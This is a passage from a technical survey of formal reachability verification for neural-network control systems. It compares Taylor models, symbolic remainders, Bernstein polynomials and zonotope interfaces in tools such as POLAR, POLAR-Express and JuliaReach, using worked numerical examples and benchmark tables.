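The rotation can widen the remainder, because QᵀI is a rotated box that must be enclosed in a new box. In two dimensions, this can make the remainder up to √2 times as wide. The printed algorithm uses I instead of QᵀI in the composition step, presumably a misprint, since I need not contain the rotated error. It is also hard to say how much the rotation helps inside a network. A neuron's input is a single number, and the interval bound of a linear polynomial over a box is already exact. The published results compare complete tools, so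 they don't isolate the rotation's effect.

When a Taylor model's remainder has grown, shrink wrapping replaces the model with a slightly larger one that has no remainder, so later steps handle the former error symbolically. The standard method multiplies the model by M⁻¹ and inflates the polynomial until it covers the remainder. A cruder version puts a box around the whole model and describes the box with one new variable per dimension. Ivanov and colleagues found that this version lost no precision in their first experiments. Verisig 2.0 uses the cruder version when the remainder exceeds both 10⁻⁶ and 1 per cent of the model's total range.

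In the example above, the error makes up 9 per cent of the state's range, so the rule applies. The state becomes x₁ = 0.11s₁ and x₂ = 0.11s₂ with no remainder. Carrying this through the same two layers gives u₁ a remainder of ±0.0128 instead of ±0.0510. The linear coefficients are a tenth larger, but the overall enclosure is tighter.

The replacement did not enlarge the state set here because the set was already a box. For the diagonal strip, it would multiply the area by six. The new variables also no longer refer to the initial state, so the model loses the dependence that the polynomial recorded. Ivanov and colleagues warn that if shrink wrapping happens too often, the loss of information can add more error than shrink wrapping removes. Huang and colleagues argue that composing Taylor models often remains a source of overestimation even with both techniques.

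### Symbolic remainders

POLAR aims to reduce the largest error in the error table, which comes from passing the old remainder through one linear map after another. It stores the remainder as a box together with the matrices that have acted on it, and multiplies the matrices together before applying them to the box.

If a tool applies the rotation A with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) to the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] and puts a new box around the set after each rotation, the half-width grows to 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 after one rotation and 1.4² = 1.96 after two. Multiplying the matrices first gives A², with rows (0.28, −0.96) and (0.96, 0.28), and a half-width of 0.28 + 0.96 = 1.24. After ten rotations, repeated boxing gives a half-width of 28.9, whereas multiplying first never gives more than √2 for any number of rotations.

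The difference grows with layer width. If two n × n weight matrices have independent, normally distributed entries with mean zero, boxing after each matrix gives a remainder about √(2n/π) times as wide as multiplying the matrices first. For n = 64 this factor is about 6.4, and each further layer multiplies the ratio by about 6.4 again. Each entry of the product is a sum whose positive and negative terms largely cancel, and boxing between the matrices loses this cancellation. Trained weights are not random, so this is only a rough guide.

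In a network, the activation functions sit between the matrices. Let Qᵢ be the diagonal matrix of the linear coefficients of the activation polynomials in layer i. The linear part of the layer multiplies the incoming remainder by QᵢWᵢ. Everything else that enters the remainder in layer i (the quadratic and higher terms, the truncated terms and the activation error) goes into a new interval vector Jᵢ. With I₁ for the remainder of the network's input and qᵢ for the polynomial part, the output of the first layer is

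q₁ + J₁ + Q₁W₁·I₁

and the output of the second is

q₂ + J₂ + Q₂W₂·J₁ + Q₂W₂Q₁W₁·I₁.

Each new layer multiplies all the stored matrices by QᵢWᵢ from the left and adds one new interval. After layer i, the remainder is

Jᵢ + QᵢWᵢ·Jᵢ₋₁ + QᵢWᵢQᵢ₋₁Wᵢ₋₁·Jᵢ₋₂ + … + QᵢWᵢ⋯Q₁W₁·I₁.

The algorithm keeps two lists, one of matrix products and one of the intervals J. Layer i requires i − 1 updates of stored products, so a network with ten layers needs 45 extra matrix multiplications. The amount of computation is quadratic in the number of layers, whereas the basic algorithm's is linear. The number of neurons in the widest layer limits the size of the matrices. The algorithm has to evaluate the sum at every layer because it needs the input intervals of a layer's neurons before it can choose their polynomials. If only the final output mattered, one backward pass through the matrices would be enough and the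 amount of computation would stay linear.

In the example network, Q₁ has diagonal entries 0.786448 and 1, and W₂Q₁W₁ has rows (1.786448, 0.213552) and (0.213552, 1.786448). Each row sums to 2, so the original error of 0.01 reaches the second layer as ±0.0200, compared with ±0.0357 when the error is boxed after the first layer. This reduces the remainder of u₁ from 0.0510 to 0.0382. The quadratic term still uses the boxed remainder, because a product of two uncertain quantities is not linear in the error and so cannot be stored as a matrix that multiplies it.

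| Method | Remainder of u₁ | Half-width of the range of u₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor models alone | ±0.0510 | 0.2137 |
| Symbolic remainders | ±0.0382 | 0.2009 |
| Shrink wrapping before the first layer | ±0.0128 | 0.1918 |
| Exact range | none | 0.1749 |

Shrink wrapping works better here because the state set is a box. Unlike shrink wrapping, symbolic remainders leave the polynomial and its dependence on the initial state unchanged.

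### The quadrotor ablation

Huang and colleagues measured each technique's contribution by switching the techniques on and off for one system, the quadrotor with 12 state variables. Its controller has three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons and three outputs, and it acts every 0.1 seconds. The six position and velocity variables start anywhere within a given radius of zero, and the angles and their rates start at zero. After 50 control steps, the altitude must be between 0.94 and 1.06.

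The table shows the width of the altitude's remainder at the last step, in thousandths, followed by the running time. The percentages are the share of the 9,600 neuron enclosures that used a Bernstein polynomial. A dash means the tool could not compute all 50 steps.

| Radius | Order | Taylor models alone | With symbolic remainders | With Bernstein polynomials | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
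| 0.05 | 2 | 0.75, 229 s | 0.13, 233 s | 0.68, 228 s (5.79%) | 0.12, 231 s (1.34%) |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.52, 273 s | 0.065, 251 s | 0.50, 274 s (3.62%) | 0.065, 251 s (0%) |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.49, 332 s | 0.062, 270 s | 0.47, 336 s (3.57%) | 0.062, 270 s (0%) |
| 0.1 | 2 | – | 2.3, 319 s | 10, 325 s (9.68%) | 1.1, 289 s (4.80%) |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.8, 352 s | 0.22, 287 s | 1.7, 349 s (6.85%) | 0.22, 287 s (0%) |
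| 0.1 | 4 | 1.6, 431 s | 0.19, 304 s | 1.5, 427 s (6.70%) | 0.19, 304 s (0%) |
| 0.2 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.2 | 3 | 9.0, 721 s | 1.9, 412 s | 7.8, 670 s (4.03%) | 1.6, 394 s (0.77%) |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5.0, 761 s | 0.92, 403 s | 4.7, 728 s (4.38%) | 0.81, 396 s (0.07%) |
| 0.4 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.4 | 3 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.4 | 4 | – | – | – | 37, 1,271 s (3.25%) |

Most of the improvement comes from symbolic remainders. They make the final remainder 4.7 to 8.4 times narrower in the cases where plain Taylor models finish. They also reduce the running time in all of these cases except the easiest, despite the extra matrix products. At radius 0.2 and order 4, the time falls from 761 to 403 seconds. Huang and colleagues attribute the speedup to tighter enclosures, which leave a smaller set of states to process in later steps.

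Raising the order can also save time. At radius 0.1 with symbolic remainders, raising it from 2 to 3 makes the remainder ten times narrower and the run 32 seconds shorter. Raising it to 4 narrows the remainder by only a further 14 per cent and takes longer.

Without symbolic remainders, Bernstein polynomials narrow the result by only 4 to 13 per cent in the cases that plain Taylor models can complete, and POLAR uses them for at most 9.68 per cent of the neurons. They help more on problems near the limit of what the tool can handle. At radius 0.1 and order 2, plain Taylor models fail, but adding Bernstein polynomials lets the run finish. At radius 0.4, only the run with both Bernstein polynomials and symbolic remainders finishes.

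Such a small share of the neurons can determine the outcome because each neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. A single neuron with a wide input interval and a large Taylor remainder therefore widens the input intervals of the whole next layer, which makes the Taylor remainders there larger too. Symbolic remainders keep most intervals narrow, so POLAR uses fewer Bernstein polynomials when both techniques are on.

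Even the successful run at radius 0.4 has little margin. Its remainder is 0.037 wide, almost a third of the width of the target band for the altitude. The ablation covers only one plant with one controller, so the factors may differ for other plants or controllers.

### Network size and parallel computation

Huang and colleagues also varied the size of the quadrotor's controller, from two to five layers and from 64 to 200 neurons per layer, with an initial radius of 0.05. POLAR proved that the system reaches its target at step 50 in every case, and they report that the running time scales well with depth and width. The extra computation for symbolic remainders grows quadratically with the number of layers, but it is small at these depths, since a network with five hidden layers and an output layer needs only 15 extra matrix products.

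The size of the initial set is the greater obstacle. In the ablation with both techniques at order 4, the running time grows from 270 seconds at radius 0.05 to 396 seconds at 0.2 and 1,271 seconds at 0.4. A larger set makes it harder to track how states depend on the initial state, and the Taylor models must keep more terms.

The Taylor models for the neurons in a layer can be computed in parallel, because each depends only on the previous layer. Verisig 2.0 used this parallelism. In tests by Ivanov and colleagues, using 40 cores reduced the time for a car-on-a-hill benchmark with 200 neurons per layer from 4,311 to 1,241 seconds. For a racing car benchmark with 64 neurons per layer, it reduced the time by only 7 per cent.

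POLAR-Express added the same kind of parallelism to POLAR, for both the affine maps and the activation functions. Wang and colleagues compared its running time with one thread and with twelve on a six-core processor. For networks without ReLU neurons, the single-threaded version is identical to POLAR, so the comparison measures the speedup over POLAR. The times below cover only the network part of the computation.

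| System | Network inputs | Controller | One thread | Twelve threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 2 | ReLU, 2 × 20 | 0.09 s | 0.54 s |
| Benchmark 5 | 3 | tanh, 3 × 100 | 3.8 s | 4.2 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | tanh, 3 × 20 | 4.4 s | 2.6 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | sigmoid, 3 × 64 | 10.1 s | 8.0 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 6 | tanh, 2 × 64 | 25.5 s | 15.8 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | sigmoid, 3 × 64 | 809.4 s | 316.8 s |

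Using twelve threads makes the network part of the quadrotor analysis 2.6 times faster but the smallest case six times slower. The difference seems to depend on the work per neuron. The number of neurons does not explain it, since the controller of benchmark 5 has the widest layers and also runs slower with twelve threads. With three variables, the polynomials are so short that managing the threads takes longer than the arithmetic, while with twelve variables each polynomial has many more terms and the overhead is small by comparison.

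The time for the whole quadrotor run falls from 1,007 to 529 seconds, a factor of 1.9. Computing the plant's flowpipes takes about 200 seconds in either run, and the additional threads do not speed it up. Even if the network computation took no time, the complete analysis would therefore be only about five times faster than POLAR.

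## Joining the controller's Taylor model to the plant's flowpipes

The layer-by-layer computation produces one Taylor model for each control input, but the plant's flowpipe computation needs a starting set that covers the state and the control inputs together. At the sampling time jδ, the state is a Taylor model p(x₀) + I in the initial state x₀, and the network's output is a Taylor model q(x₀) + J in the same variables. In POLAR, Huang and colleagues compute the flowpipe of x′ = f(x, u), u′ = 0 from this pair without changing either polynomial.

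The tool divides the control step into N equal segments and computes a flowpipe Fᵢ(x₀, τ) for each, where τ is the time since the segment began. It eliminates τ at the end of each segment but keeps the initial-state variables x₀ throughout the computation.

Huang and colleagues prove that substituting a particular initial state c gives a box, Fᵢ(c, τ), that contains the state of the trajectory from c at the corresponding time. If a flowpipe touches an unsafe region, we can therefore use Fᵢ to identify which initial states could be responsible.

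### The second step of the scalar loop

In the scalar loop from the first section (x′ = u, u = −tanh(x), a control step of 0.5, initial states 0.5 + s with s in [−0.1, 0.1]), the state after the first step and the network's response to it are

x₁ ∈ 0.268941 + 0.606776s + [0, 0.001911]

u₁ ∈ −0.262640 − 0.564921s + [−0.001780, 0.001125].

Because u₁ is constant during the step, the Picard operator gives the solution x₁ + t·u₁ in one round. With two segments of 0.25, the first ends at

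0.203281 + 0.465546s + [−0.000445, 0.002193]

and the second at

x₂ ∈ 0.137621 + 0.324316s + [−0.000890, 0.002474].

This enclosure is the same as the one found earlier with a single segment of 0.5, because the number of segments makes no difference for this linear plant. It is 0.0682 wide, and the exact width is 0.0650. For the initial state 0.6, where s = 0.1, the formula gives the box [0.16916, 0.17253], and the true state is 0.17155.

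Most of the gap closes with second-order Taylor models in s. The first step then gives

x₁ ∈ 0.268941 + 0.606776s + 0.181716s² + [−0.000081, 0.000081],

and the second gives

tanh(x₁) ∈ 0.262640 + 0.564921s + 0.079153s² + [−0.000201, 0.000201]

x₂ ∈ 0.137621 + 0.324316s + 0.142140s² + [−0.000182, 0.000182].

This polynomial increases with s over the whole domain, so its endpoint values give its exact range, which has width 0.0652. Interval arithmetic would bound s and s² separately and give a width of 0.0666.

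The table compares other ways to compute the second step. Except for the second-order row, they all start from the first-order model of x₁.

| Treatment of the second step | Width of x₂ |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.0650 |
| State and control input as second-order models in s | 0.0652 |
| State replaced by a box with a new variable | 0.0665 |
| State and control input as first-order models in s | 0.0682 |
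| State as a model in s, control input as an interval | 0.1806 |
| Every product of s and t truncated | 0.1812 |

In the fifth row, the control input keeps its exact range, [−0.3199, −0.2053], but loses its dependence on s. The state's coefficient of s then stays at 0.607 instead of falling to 0.324, and the resulting enclosure is almost three times too wide.

### Where the correlation gets lost

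The remainders contain no variables, so an error shared by the state and the control input cannot cancel, as the first-order calculation for the scalar loop showed.

Truncation can cause a larger loss of accuracy. The control input affects the state through t·u₁, which contains the degree-2 product of s and t. An order-1 computation that counts the degree in s and t together moves this product into the remainder, where it adds ±0.0282. The result is slightly worse than with an interval, even though a linear function of s approximated the control input well. Shorter segments do not help, because the truncated terms add up to the same ±0.0282 over the control step.

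This explains why DiffReach, a reachability tool for graphics processors, uses unusual Taylor models that contain only a constant, linear terms and products of τ with the variables (Shen and Chou, 2026, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*). The scalar loop needs only the products with τ, and leaving out all other quadratic terms reduces the storage for n state variables from the order of n³ numbers to the order of n².

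Correlation can also disappear when a tool re-initialises the domain, replacing the state's Taylor model with a box and new variables. In the scalar loop this makes the enclosure tighter, because an interval is already a box and the new variable absorbs the old remainder. In two dimensions it can discard the relation between state variables. Take a cart with p′ = v and v′ = u, the linear controller u = −p − v, a control step of 0.5, and initial values p = 0.1s₁ and v = 0.1s₂ with s₁ and s₂ in [−1, 1]. After one step,

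p = 0.0875s₁ + 0.0375s₂ and v = −0.05s₁ + 0.05s₂.

If the tool keeps these variables, it gets the exact half-widths after the second step, 0.109 for the position and 0.075 for the velocity. If it instead starts the second step from the box p = 0.125r₁, v = 0.1r₂, the half-widths are 0.147 and 0.113.

New variables are still useful because the arithmetic works best on domains centred at zero. The fix is to store how they depend on the old ones, here r₁ = 0.7s₁ + 0.3s₂ and r₂ = −0.5s₁ + 0.5s₂. The second step gives p = 0.109375r₁ + 0.0375r₂, and substituting the stored relations restores the half-width of 0.109. Shen and Chou do this in every segment and also keep a short list of symbolic remainders.

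Earlier combinations of Taylor models and network bounds have been criticised for typically passing only intervals between the two parts, with POLAR cited as one example. The criticism applies to tools that compute the network's output range separately, but not to POLAR, whose soundness proof starts each control step from a Taylor model of the control input in x₀.

### Order and time step

The network and the plant can each limit the accuracy of the loop. The remainder J of the control input acts for the whole control step, so for a plant like the scalar one it adds δ·J to the state no matter how finely the tool divides the step. In the first-order example this is 0.5 · 0.0029 = 0.00145. Once the plant's error is well below that, shorter segments add computation time with little gain in accuracy.

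Shorter segments greatly reduce the truncation error from high powers of τ, but they do little to reduce the error from terms such as s⁴τ, which add up over the control step in the same way as the product s·t. A higher order or a smaller initial set reduces that error.

For ReachNN, Huang and colleagues chose Taylor-model orders between 5 and 12 for the plant, depending on the degree of the polynomial approximating the network, and time steps between 1/10 and 1/100. The high orders make sense because a Bernstein polynomial of degree 3 in each of two variables contains terms up to total degree 6. Layer-by-layer tools can use lower orders, and POLAR's quadrotor experiments used orders 2 to 4.

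The plant's share of the running time depends on the system. In POLAR-Express with twelve threads, computing the plant's flowpipes takes 29.7 of 45.5 seconds for a spacecraft docking problem, but only 0.6 of 8.6 seconds for an attitude controller. According to Wang and colleagues, the main limits on scaling are the length of the control step, the number of steps and the number of state variables, because the polynomials have to carry the dependence on x₀ through the plant's nonlinear motion.

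### Scaled inputs: the docking problem

Real controllers rarely receive the raw state, so before computing flowpipes, POLAR-Express encloses four maps in sequence: the sensor reading, the pre-processing, the network and the post-processing. Each step takes a Taylor model in x₀ and returns another.

The docking problem has a spacecraft at position (x, y) with velocity (v_x, v_y), which must reach the origin without exceeding a speed limit that falls as it approaches:

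v_safe = 0.2 + 0.002054·√(x² + y²).

The network has two hidden layers of 64 tanh neurons and six inputs:

(x/1000, y/1000, 2v_x, 2v_y, √(v_x² + v_y²), v_safe).

The first four are linear, so Taylor model arithmetic scales the polynomial and the remainder by the same factor and loses nothing apart from rounding. The fifth is nonlinear and depends on the third and fourth. Wang and colleagues start from v_x = v_y = −0.1378. Suppose that later in the run the velocities are −0.1378 + 0.01a and −0.1378 + 0.01b, with a and b in [−1, 1]. The speed is then

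√(v_x² + v_y²) ∈ 0.1949 − 0.00707(a + b) + [0, 0.0006].

An interval enclosure of the speed would be [0.180, 0.210] and would allow network inputs that combine a high speed with two low velocities. The Taylor model excludes nearly all of these combinations. The square root has no derivative at zero, however, so an enclosure that contains the state of rest needs another method, such as a Bernstein polynomial.

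At the output, the controller applies thrusts tanh(u_x) and tanh(u_y), which keeps them between −1 and 1. The tool can treat this as one more tanh layer. The plant equations are

v_x′ = 0.002054v_y + 3·(0.001027)²x + tanh(u_x)/12

v_y′ = −0.002054v_x + tanh(u_y)/12,

together with x′ = v_x, y′ = v_y and an equation for v_safe, which the model treats as a fifth state variable. For this last equation, Wang and colleagues print

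v_safe′ = 0.002054(x·v_x + y·v_y)/v_safe.

Differentiating the definition gives √(x² + y²) in the denominator instead. At the initial velocity, the printed equation would lower the speed limit below the craft's speed in under two seconds, so it is presumably a misprint.

The initial positions lie in [24, 26] in both coordinates, and the initial v_safe lies in [0.2697, 0.2755]. Giving v_safe its own range discards its dependence on position, which the initial set could represent with a Taylor model of v_safe in x and y. The tool still proved that the craft stays below the speed limit for all 120 control steps.

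### Clipping and other guards

Some controllers clip their output at a hard limit or switch between rules. Wang and colleagues describe such modules as guarded transitions, each of which applies a formula when its guard, a set of inequalities, holds. The guards must not overlap, and the formulas may use polynomials, roots, exponentials, logarithms, sines and cosines. Guarded transitions can also represent a lookup table.

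For each guard, the tool must restrict the Taylor model to the points that satisfy the guard's inequalities, but the resulting set is generally not a Taylor model. Domain contraction instead shrinks the box of variables while keeping every point that could satisfy the guard.

Suppose that the actuator in the scalar loop cannot push harder than 0.5. In the first step, the network's output is

v ∈ −0.462117 − 0.786448s + [0, 0.003822],

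and the controller applies v if v ≥ −0.5 and −0.5 otherwise. The first case is possible only for s ≤ 0.0531 and the second only for s ≥ 0.0481. The true switch is at s = 0.0493. The two domains overlap because the remainder blurs the position of the switch. The tool now has two enclosures for the state after the step:

- 0.268941 + 0.606776s + [0, 0.001911] for s in [−0.1, 0.0531]
- 0.25 + s for s in [0.0481, 0.1].

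Both are tight, but the computation must then track two sets, and more may appear at later steps. A tool can avoid this by writing the clipped output as −0.5 + ReLU(v + 0.5) and enclosing it like any other ReLU neuron. This keeps a single Taylor model, but enclosing the ReLU with an order-2 Bernstein polynomial adds a remainder of ±0.0114 to the control input.

That alternative works poorly when the control input jumps. In a quadrotor benchmark, the network is a classifier that selects one action from a finite list. A continuous polynomial would need a remainder at least half the size of the jump. Using guards allows each action to be handled separately. POLAR-Express verified 30 control steps of this system in 13.1 seconds.

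### Several control inputs and discrete-time plants

A network with several outputs gives one Taylor model per output, and each adds an equation uᵢ′ = 0. These equations add no variables to the polynomials, since every control input is a function of x₀. The 12-state quadrotor with three control inputs has 15 equations, but its polynomials contain only seven variables, the six initial state variables that vary and time. Because the Taylor models share variables, they also capture how the control inputs vary together, which three separate intervals would not. ReachNN\*, by contrast, accepts only controllers with one output.

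Some plants have a difference equation xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) instead of a differential equation. These need no Picard iteration, time segments or remainder guess, because the tool can evaluate f directly in Taylor model arithmetic. A standard example is the mountain car, which is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to gain speed on the opposite slope first:

pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + vₖ, vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + 0.0015uₖ − 0.0025·cos(3pₖ).

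For 150 steps from p in [−0.53, −0.5] and v = 0, POLAR-Express takes 3.0 seconds on the network and 0.12 seconds on the plant. The proof covers only the sampling times, so if the real plant moves continuously, the states in between are unverified.

### Disturbances

All of this relies on the initial state determining every later state, which, as Huang and colleagues note, holds only without noise in the plant or the measurements. An unknown constant, such as a mass known only to within 5 per cent, can be added as a state variable with derivative zero, so that the polynomials track its effect. A single variable cannot represent a disturbance that varies over time.

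Suppose the scalar plant is x′ = u + w, where w may change at any moment but stays within ±0.01. Over one control step, w can move the state by up to 0.005 in either direction. The simplest sound method adds [−0.005, 0.005] to the remainder at every step. After two steps, the first-order enclosure is 0.0930 wide, while the exact set is 0.0804 wide. The gap is four times as large as without the disturbance, because the method again counts the controller's correction as additional error. Giving the first step's disturbance its own variable reduces the width to 0.0837. Every step treated this way adds a variable for each disturbed state variable, so over a long run the tool has to merge old variables or store them as symbolic remainders.

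The tool adds the interval of measurement errors to the Taylor model that it passes to the network, but not to the state itself, since these errors change only the control input.

Shen and Chou represent sensing errors, modelling errors and disturbances as a single box around the estimated state at the start of the computation. This keeps the polynomials small and suits their application, a planner that replans from a new estimate about ten times per second. However, the box does not cover a disturbance that keeps acting after time zero, and their guarantee holds only for the learned model of the plant. They suggest adding calibrated bounds on the model's error to the reachable sets.

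## Using zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant

POLAR and its successor use Taylor models for the whole loop. On the 12-state quadrotor, most of the runtime is spent on the network, because every neuron must process a polynomial in six state variables. Much of a network's computation is multiplication by weight matrices, and a zonotope (a centre plus a sum of line segments) passes through a linear map exactly. Taylor models suit the plant better because its equations contain products, sines and roots, and a zonotope cannot represent the curvature they produce.

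Combining the two requires two conversions in every control step. The easy way is to chain existing tools, as NNV does with a zonotope-based solver for the plant and a separate set representation for the network, but this loses dependencies at every switch. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) presents an algorithm designed to keep these dependencies by changing only the interface between the plant and network tools. The algorithm is part of JuliaReach, a toolbox for reachability analysis.

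### How a zonotope passes through a network

A zonotope represents each variable as a centre plus a weighted sum of symbols that each range over [−1, 1]. Variables that share a symbol vary together. *Implementation of Taylor models in CORA 2018* (Althoff, Grebenyuk and Kochdumper, 2018) describes affine arithmetic, the arithmetic on these expressions, as a first-order Taylor model. An affine layer x ↦ Wx + b maps the centre c to Wc + b and the generator matrix G to WG exactly.

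Only the activation functions need to be approximated. JuliaReach uses the DeepZ rules, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues designed for image classifiers (*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*). Each rule replaces the activation function on the neuron's input interval [l, u] with a band between two parallel lines.

For a ReLU neuron with l < 0 < u, the band has slope λ = u/(u − l):

ReLU(z) ∈ λz + μ + μ·e, with μ = −u·l/(2(u − l)) and a new symbol e in [−1, 1].

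This is the same band as the order-1 Bernstein enclosure with the exact offset. Other slopes between 0 and 1 also give valid bands, but Singh and colleagues show that this one has the smallest area. With the Bernstein enclosure, a Taylor model would put the error ±μ into its remainder, whereas the zonotope represents the error with its own noise symbol. If two neurons in the next layer both receive this error and a later neuron subtracts one from the other, the error partly cancels.

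For the sigmoid and tanh, the slope is the smaller of the two slopes at the ends of the interval, λ = min(f′(l), f′(u)), and

f(z) ∈ λz + ½(f(u) + f(l) − λ(u + l)) + ½(f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l))·e.

This works because an S-shaped function is nowhere flatter on [l, u] than at one of the ends. The difference f(z) − λz therefore never decreases and stays between its values at l and u. (The published formula omits the outer brackets in the last term, but the accompanying figure makes clear that they belong there.)

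For tanh on [0.4, 0.6], the DeepZ rule gives 0.7116z + 0.1027 ± 0.0074. This band is almost four times as wide as the remainder of the first-order Taylor expansion, but the output range is exactly [f(l), f(u)] for any interval. On [−2, 2], the fourth-order Taylor remainder of tanh was ±4.27, while the DeepZ band is ±0.82 and its outputs stay within ±0.964. A chain of layers enclosed this way cannot produce the remainders of 10¹⁵ that Huang and colleagues saw on the quadrotor.

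The two-layer tanh network from the section on layer-by-layer propagation illustrates both sides of the trade-off. Its two inputs range over ±0.11, and the exact range of its first output u₁ has half-width 0.1749.

| Method | Half-width of the range of u₁ | Part not tied to s₁ and s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.3130 | all of it |
| Taylor models of order 2 | 0.2137 | ±0.0510 |
| DeepZ zonotope | 0.2061 | ±0.0847 |

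The zonotope contains no quadratic terms. It still gives a slightly better range than the Taylor model, but it is a worse description of how u₁ depends on the state.

The analysis takes little computation. Every neuron that needs a band adds one symbol, and the work per neuron grows linearly with the number of symbols. Singh and colleagues analysed a classifier with 88,500 hidden neurons in 133 seconds on average, and most controllers in this field have a few hundred.

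### From a Taylor model to a zonotope

Schilling and colleagues split each polynomial of the state's Taylor model, whose variables s₁, …, sₙ range over [−1, 1], into a linear and a nonlinear part. The constant terms become the zonotope's centre and the linear coefficients its first n generators. Interval arithmetic bounds the nonlinear part, and adding the remainder to that bound gives a box, which contributes one further axis-parallel generator per dimension.

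The outcome is a structured zonotope, one whose generator matrix has the form [M D] with a square matrix M and a diagonal matrix D. Their example has two variables and a quadratic term in each component:

x₁ = 1.7 − 0.5s₁ + 0.4s₂ + 0.6s₁²

x₂ = 1.2 + 0.3s₁ + 0.8s₂ + 0.6s₂².

Each quadratic term lies in [0, 0.6], that is, 0.3 ± 0.3. The zonotope is therefore

x₁ = 2.0 − 0.5s₁ + 0.4s₂ + 0.3e₁

x₂ = 1.5 + 0.3s₁ + 0.8s₂ + 0.3e₂.

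The zonotope keeps the linear terms and represents the quadratic terms with two symbols that vary independently of s₁ and s₂. It covers [0.8, 3.2] for x₁, where the true range is [1.196, 3.2], and [0.1, 2.9] for x₂, where the true range is [0.633, 2.9]. The upper bounds are exact, and all the overestimation is at the lower bounds, where the linear and quadratic terms have opposite signs.

### From a zonotope to a Taylor model

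A plant solver based on Taylor models needs its starting set as a Taylor model. The usual approach first encloses the set in a box, which discards every relation between the variables. A general zonotope has no exact Taylor-model equivalent, because it can have more generators than the Taylor model has variables, but a structured zonotope has one. The columns of M become the linear coefficients of the polynomials, and the entries of D become the remainders. In the example, this gives x₁ ∈ 2.0 − 0.5s₁ + 0.4s₂ + [−0.3, 0.3] and the corresponding expression for x₂.

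Converting a structured zonotope to a Taylor model and back returns the same zonotope. Converting the state from a Taylor model to a zonotope and back would replace its quadratic terms with remainders at every control step. The algorithm therefore keeps the original Taylor model of the state for the plant and uses the zonotope only as input to the network.

### One control cycle

The full algorithm repeats these steps, starting from a Taylor model of the initial set:

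1. Convert the Taylor model of the state to a structured zonotope. If the controller preprocesses its inputs with an affine map, apply the map to the zonotope. Apply more complicated maps to the Taylor model before converting.
2. Propagate the zonotope through the network with DeepZ, then apply any postprocessing, such as subtracting a constant from the output.
3. Reduce the output to a structured zonotope. With m control inputs, this leaves m general generators and m axis-aligned ones. A standard reduction method boxes the surplus generators.
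4. Convert this zonotope to a Taylor model of the control inputs.
5. Merge it with the stored Taylor model of the state, which gives a Taylor model in n + m dimensions.
6. Compute the plant's flowpipes over one control step from this set, evaluate the last one at the sampling time, and keep the n state components.

The variables in steps 4 and 5 determine which correlations are kept. The state components keep their polynomials, and with them their relations to one another, including nonlinear ones. If there are several control inputs, M preserves a linear relation among them. As the paper describes the conversion, however, the control inputs become independent of the state, because their polynomials use their own m variables, each ranging over [−1, 1], and the reduction in step 3 does not record which generators came from which state variable. With a single control input, the plant solver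 therefore receives only an interval.

Schilling and colleagues justify the merging step by noting that the state model does not depend on the inputs, which is true only at first. After one control step, the state's polynomials contain the old control input's variables, because that input has affected the state. A sound implementation must either give the next control input fresh variables or first move the old terms into the remainder. The printed algorithm does not show which it does.

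### What the missing link costs

The output of DeepZ contains enough information to keep the link because it still uses the input's symbols. Take the two-variable state above and a controller with one neuron, u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2). If x₁ stays constant and x₂′ = −u for a control step of 0.5, the new value of x₂ is x₂ − 0.5u.

The zonotope puts the neuron's input at 1.5 − 0.2s₁ + 1.2s₂ + 0.3e₁ + 0.3e₂, which ranges over [−0.5, 3.5]. The true input never falls below 0.28, so the neuron is always active and needs no approximation. The conversion has hidden this, and the ReLU rule applies with λ = 0.875 and μ = 0.21875:

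u = 1.53125 − 0.175s₁ + 1.05s₂ + 0.2625e₁ + 0.2625e₂ + 0.21875e₃.

If s₁ and s₂ keep their meaning and the other three symbols become a remainder, subtracting half of u from the state's polynomial gives

x₂ ∈ 0.434 + 0.3875s₁ + 0.275s₂ + 0.6s₂² + [−0.372, 0.372].

The controller's correction lowers the coefficient of s₂ from 0.8 to 0.275. If u has its own variable, the coefficient stays at 0.8 and the whole range of u adds to the width.

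| Treatment of the control input | Width of x₂ after the step |
|---|---|
| Exact | 1.37 |
| Matched to s₁ and s₂, with the quadratic terms restored | 1.68 |
| Matched to s₁ and s₂ | 2.43 |
| Own variable, as in the printed conversion | 4.24 |
| Own variable, with the state boxed before the network | 4.32 |

The second row uses the fact that e₁ stands for 2s₁² − 1 and e₂ for 2s₂² − 1, so neither is free. A method that keeps these relations can restore the quadratic terms, and polynomial zonotopes do so by design. The last two rows differ little, so in this example the structured zonotope gains almost nothing over a box unless its generators are matched afterwards.

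In the scalar loop, giving u its own variable produces the same growing widths as plain intervals, because with only one state variable the algorithm has no relations between state variables to preserve. Matching the generators gives widths of 0.1362 after one step and 0.0778 after two, close to the exact widths of 0.1214 and 0.0650.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) makes a similar criticism. It argues that using structured zonotopes as an interface only partly reduces the loss of dependency, and proposes keeping the same symbols throughout the loop to preserve the linear relations between plant and controller. The method limits the number of independent symbols to keep the computation manageable, and uses the remaining symbols to decide how to partition the initial set. However, it considers discrete-time systems, so it needs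 no flowpipes.

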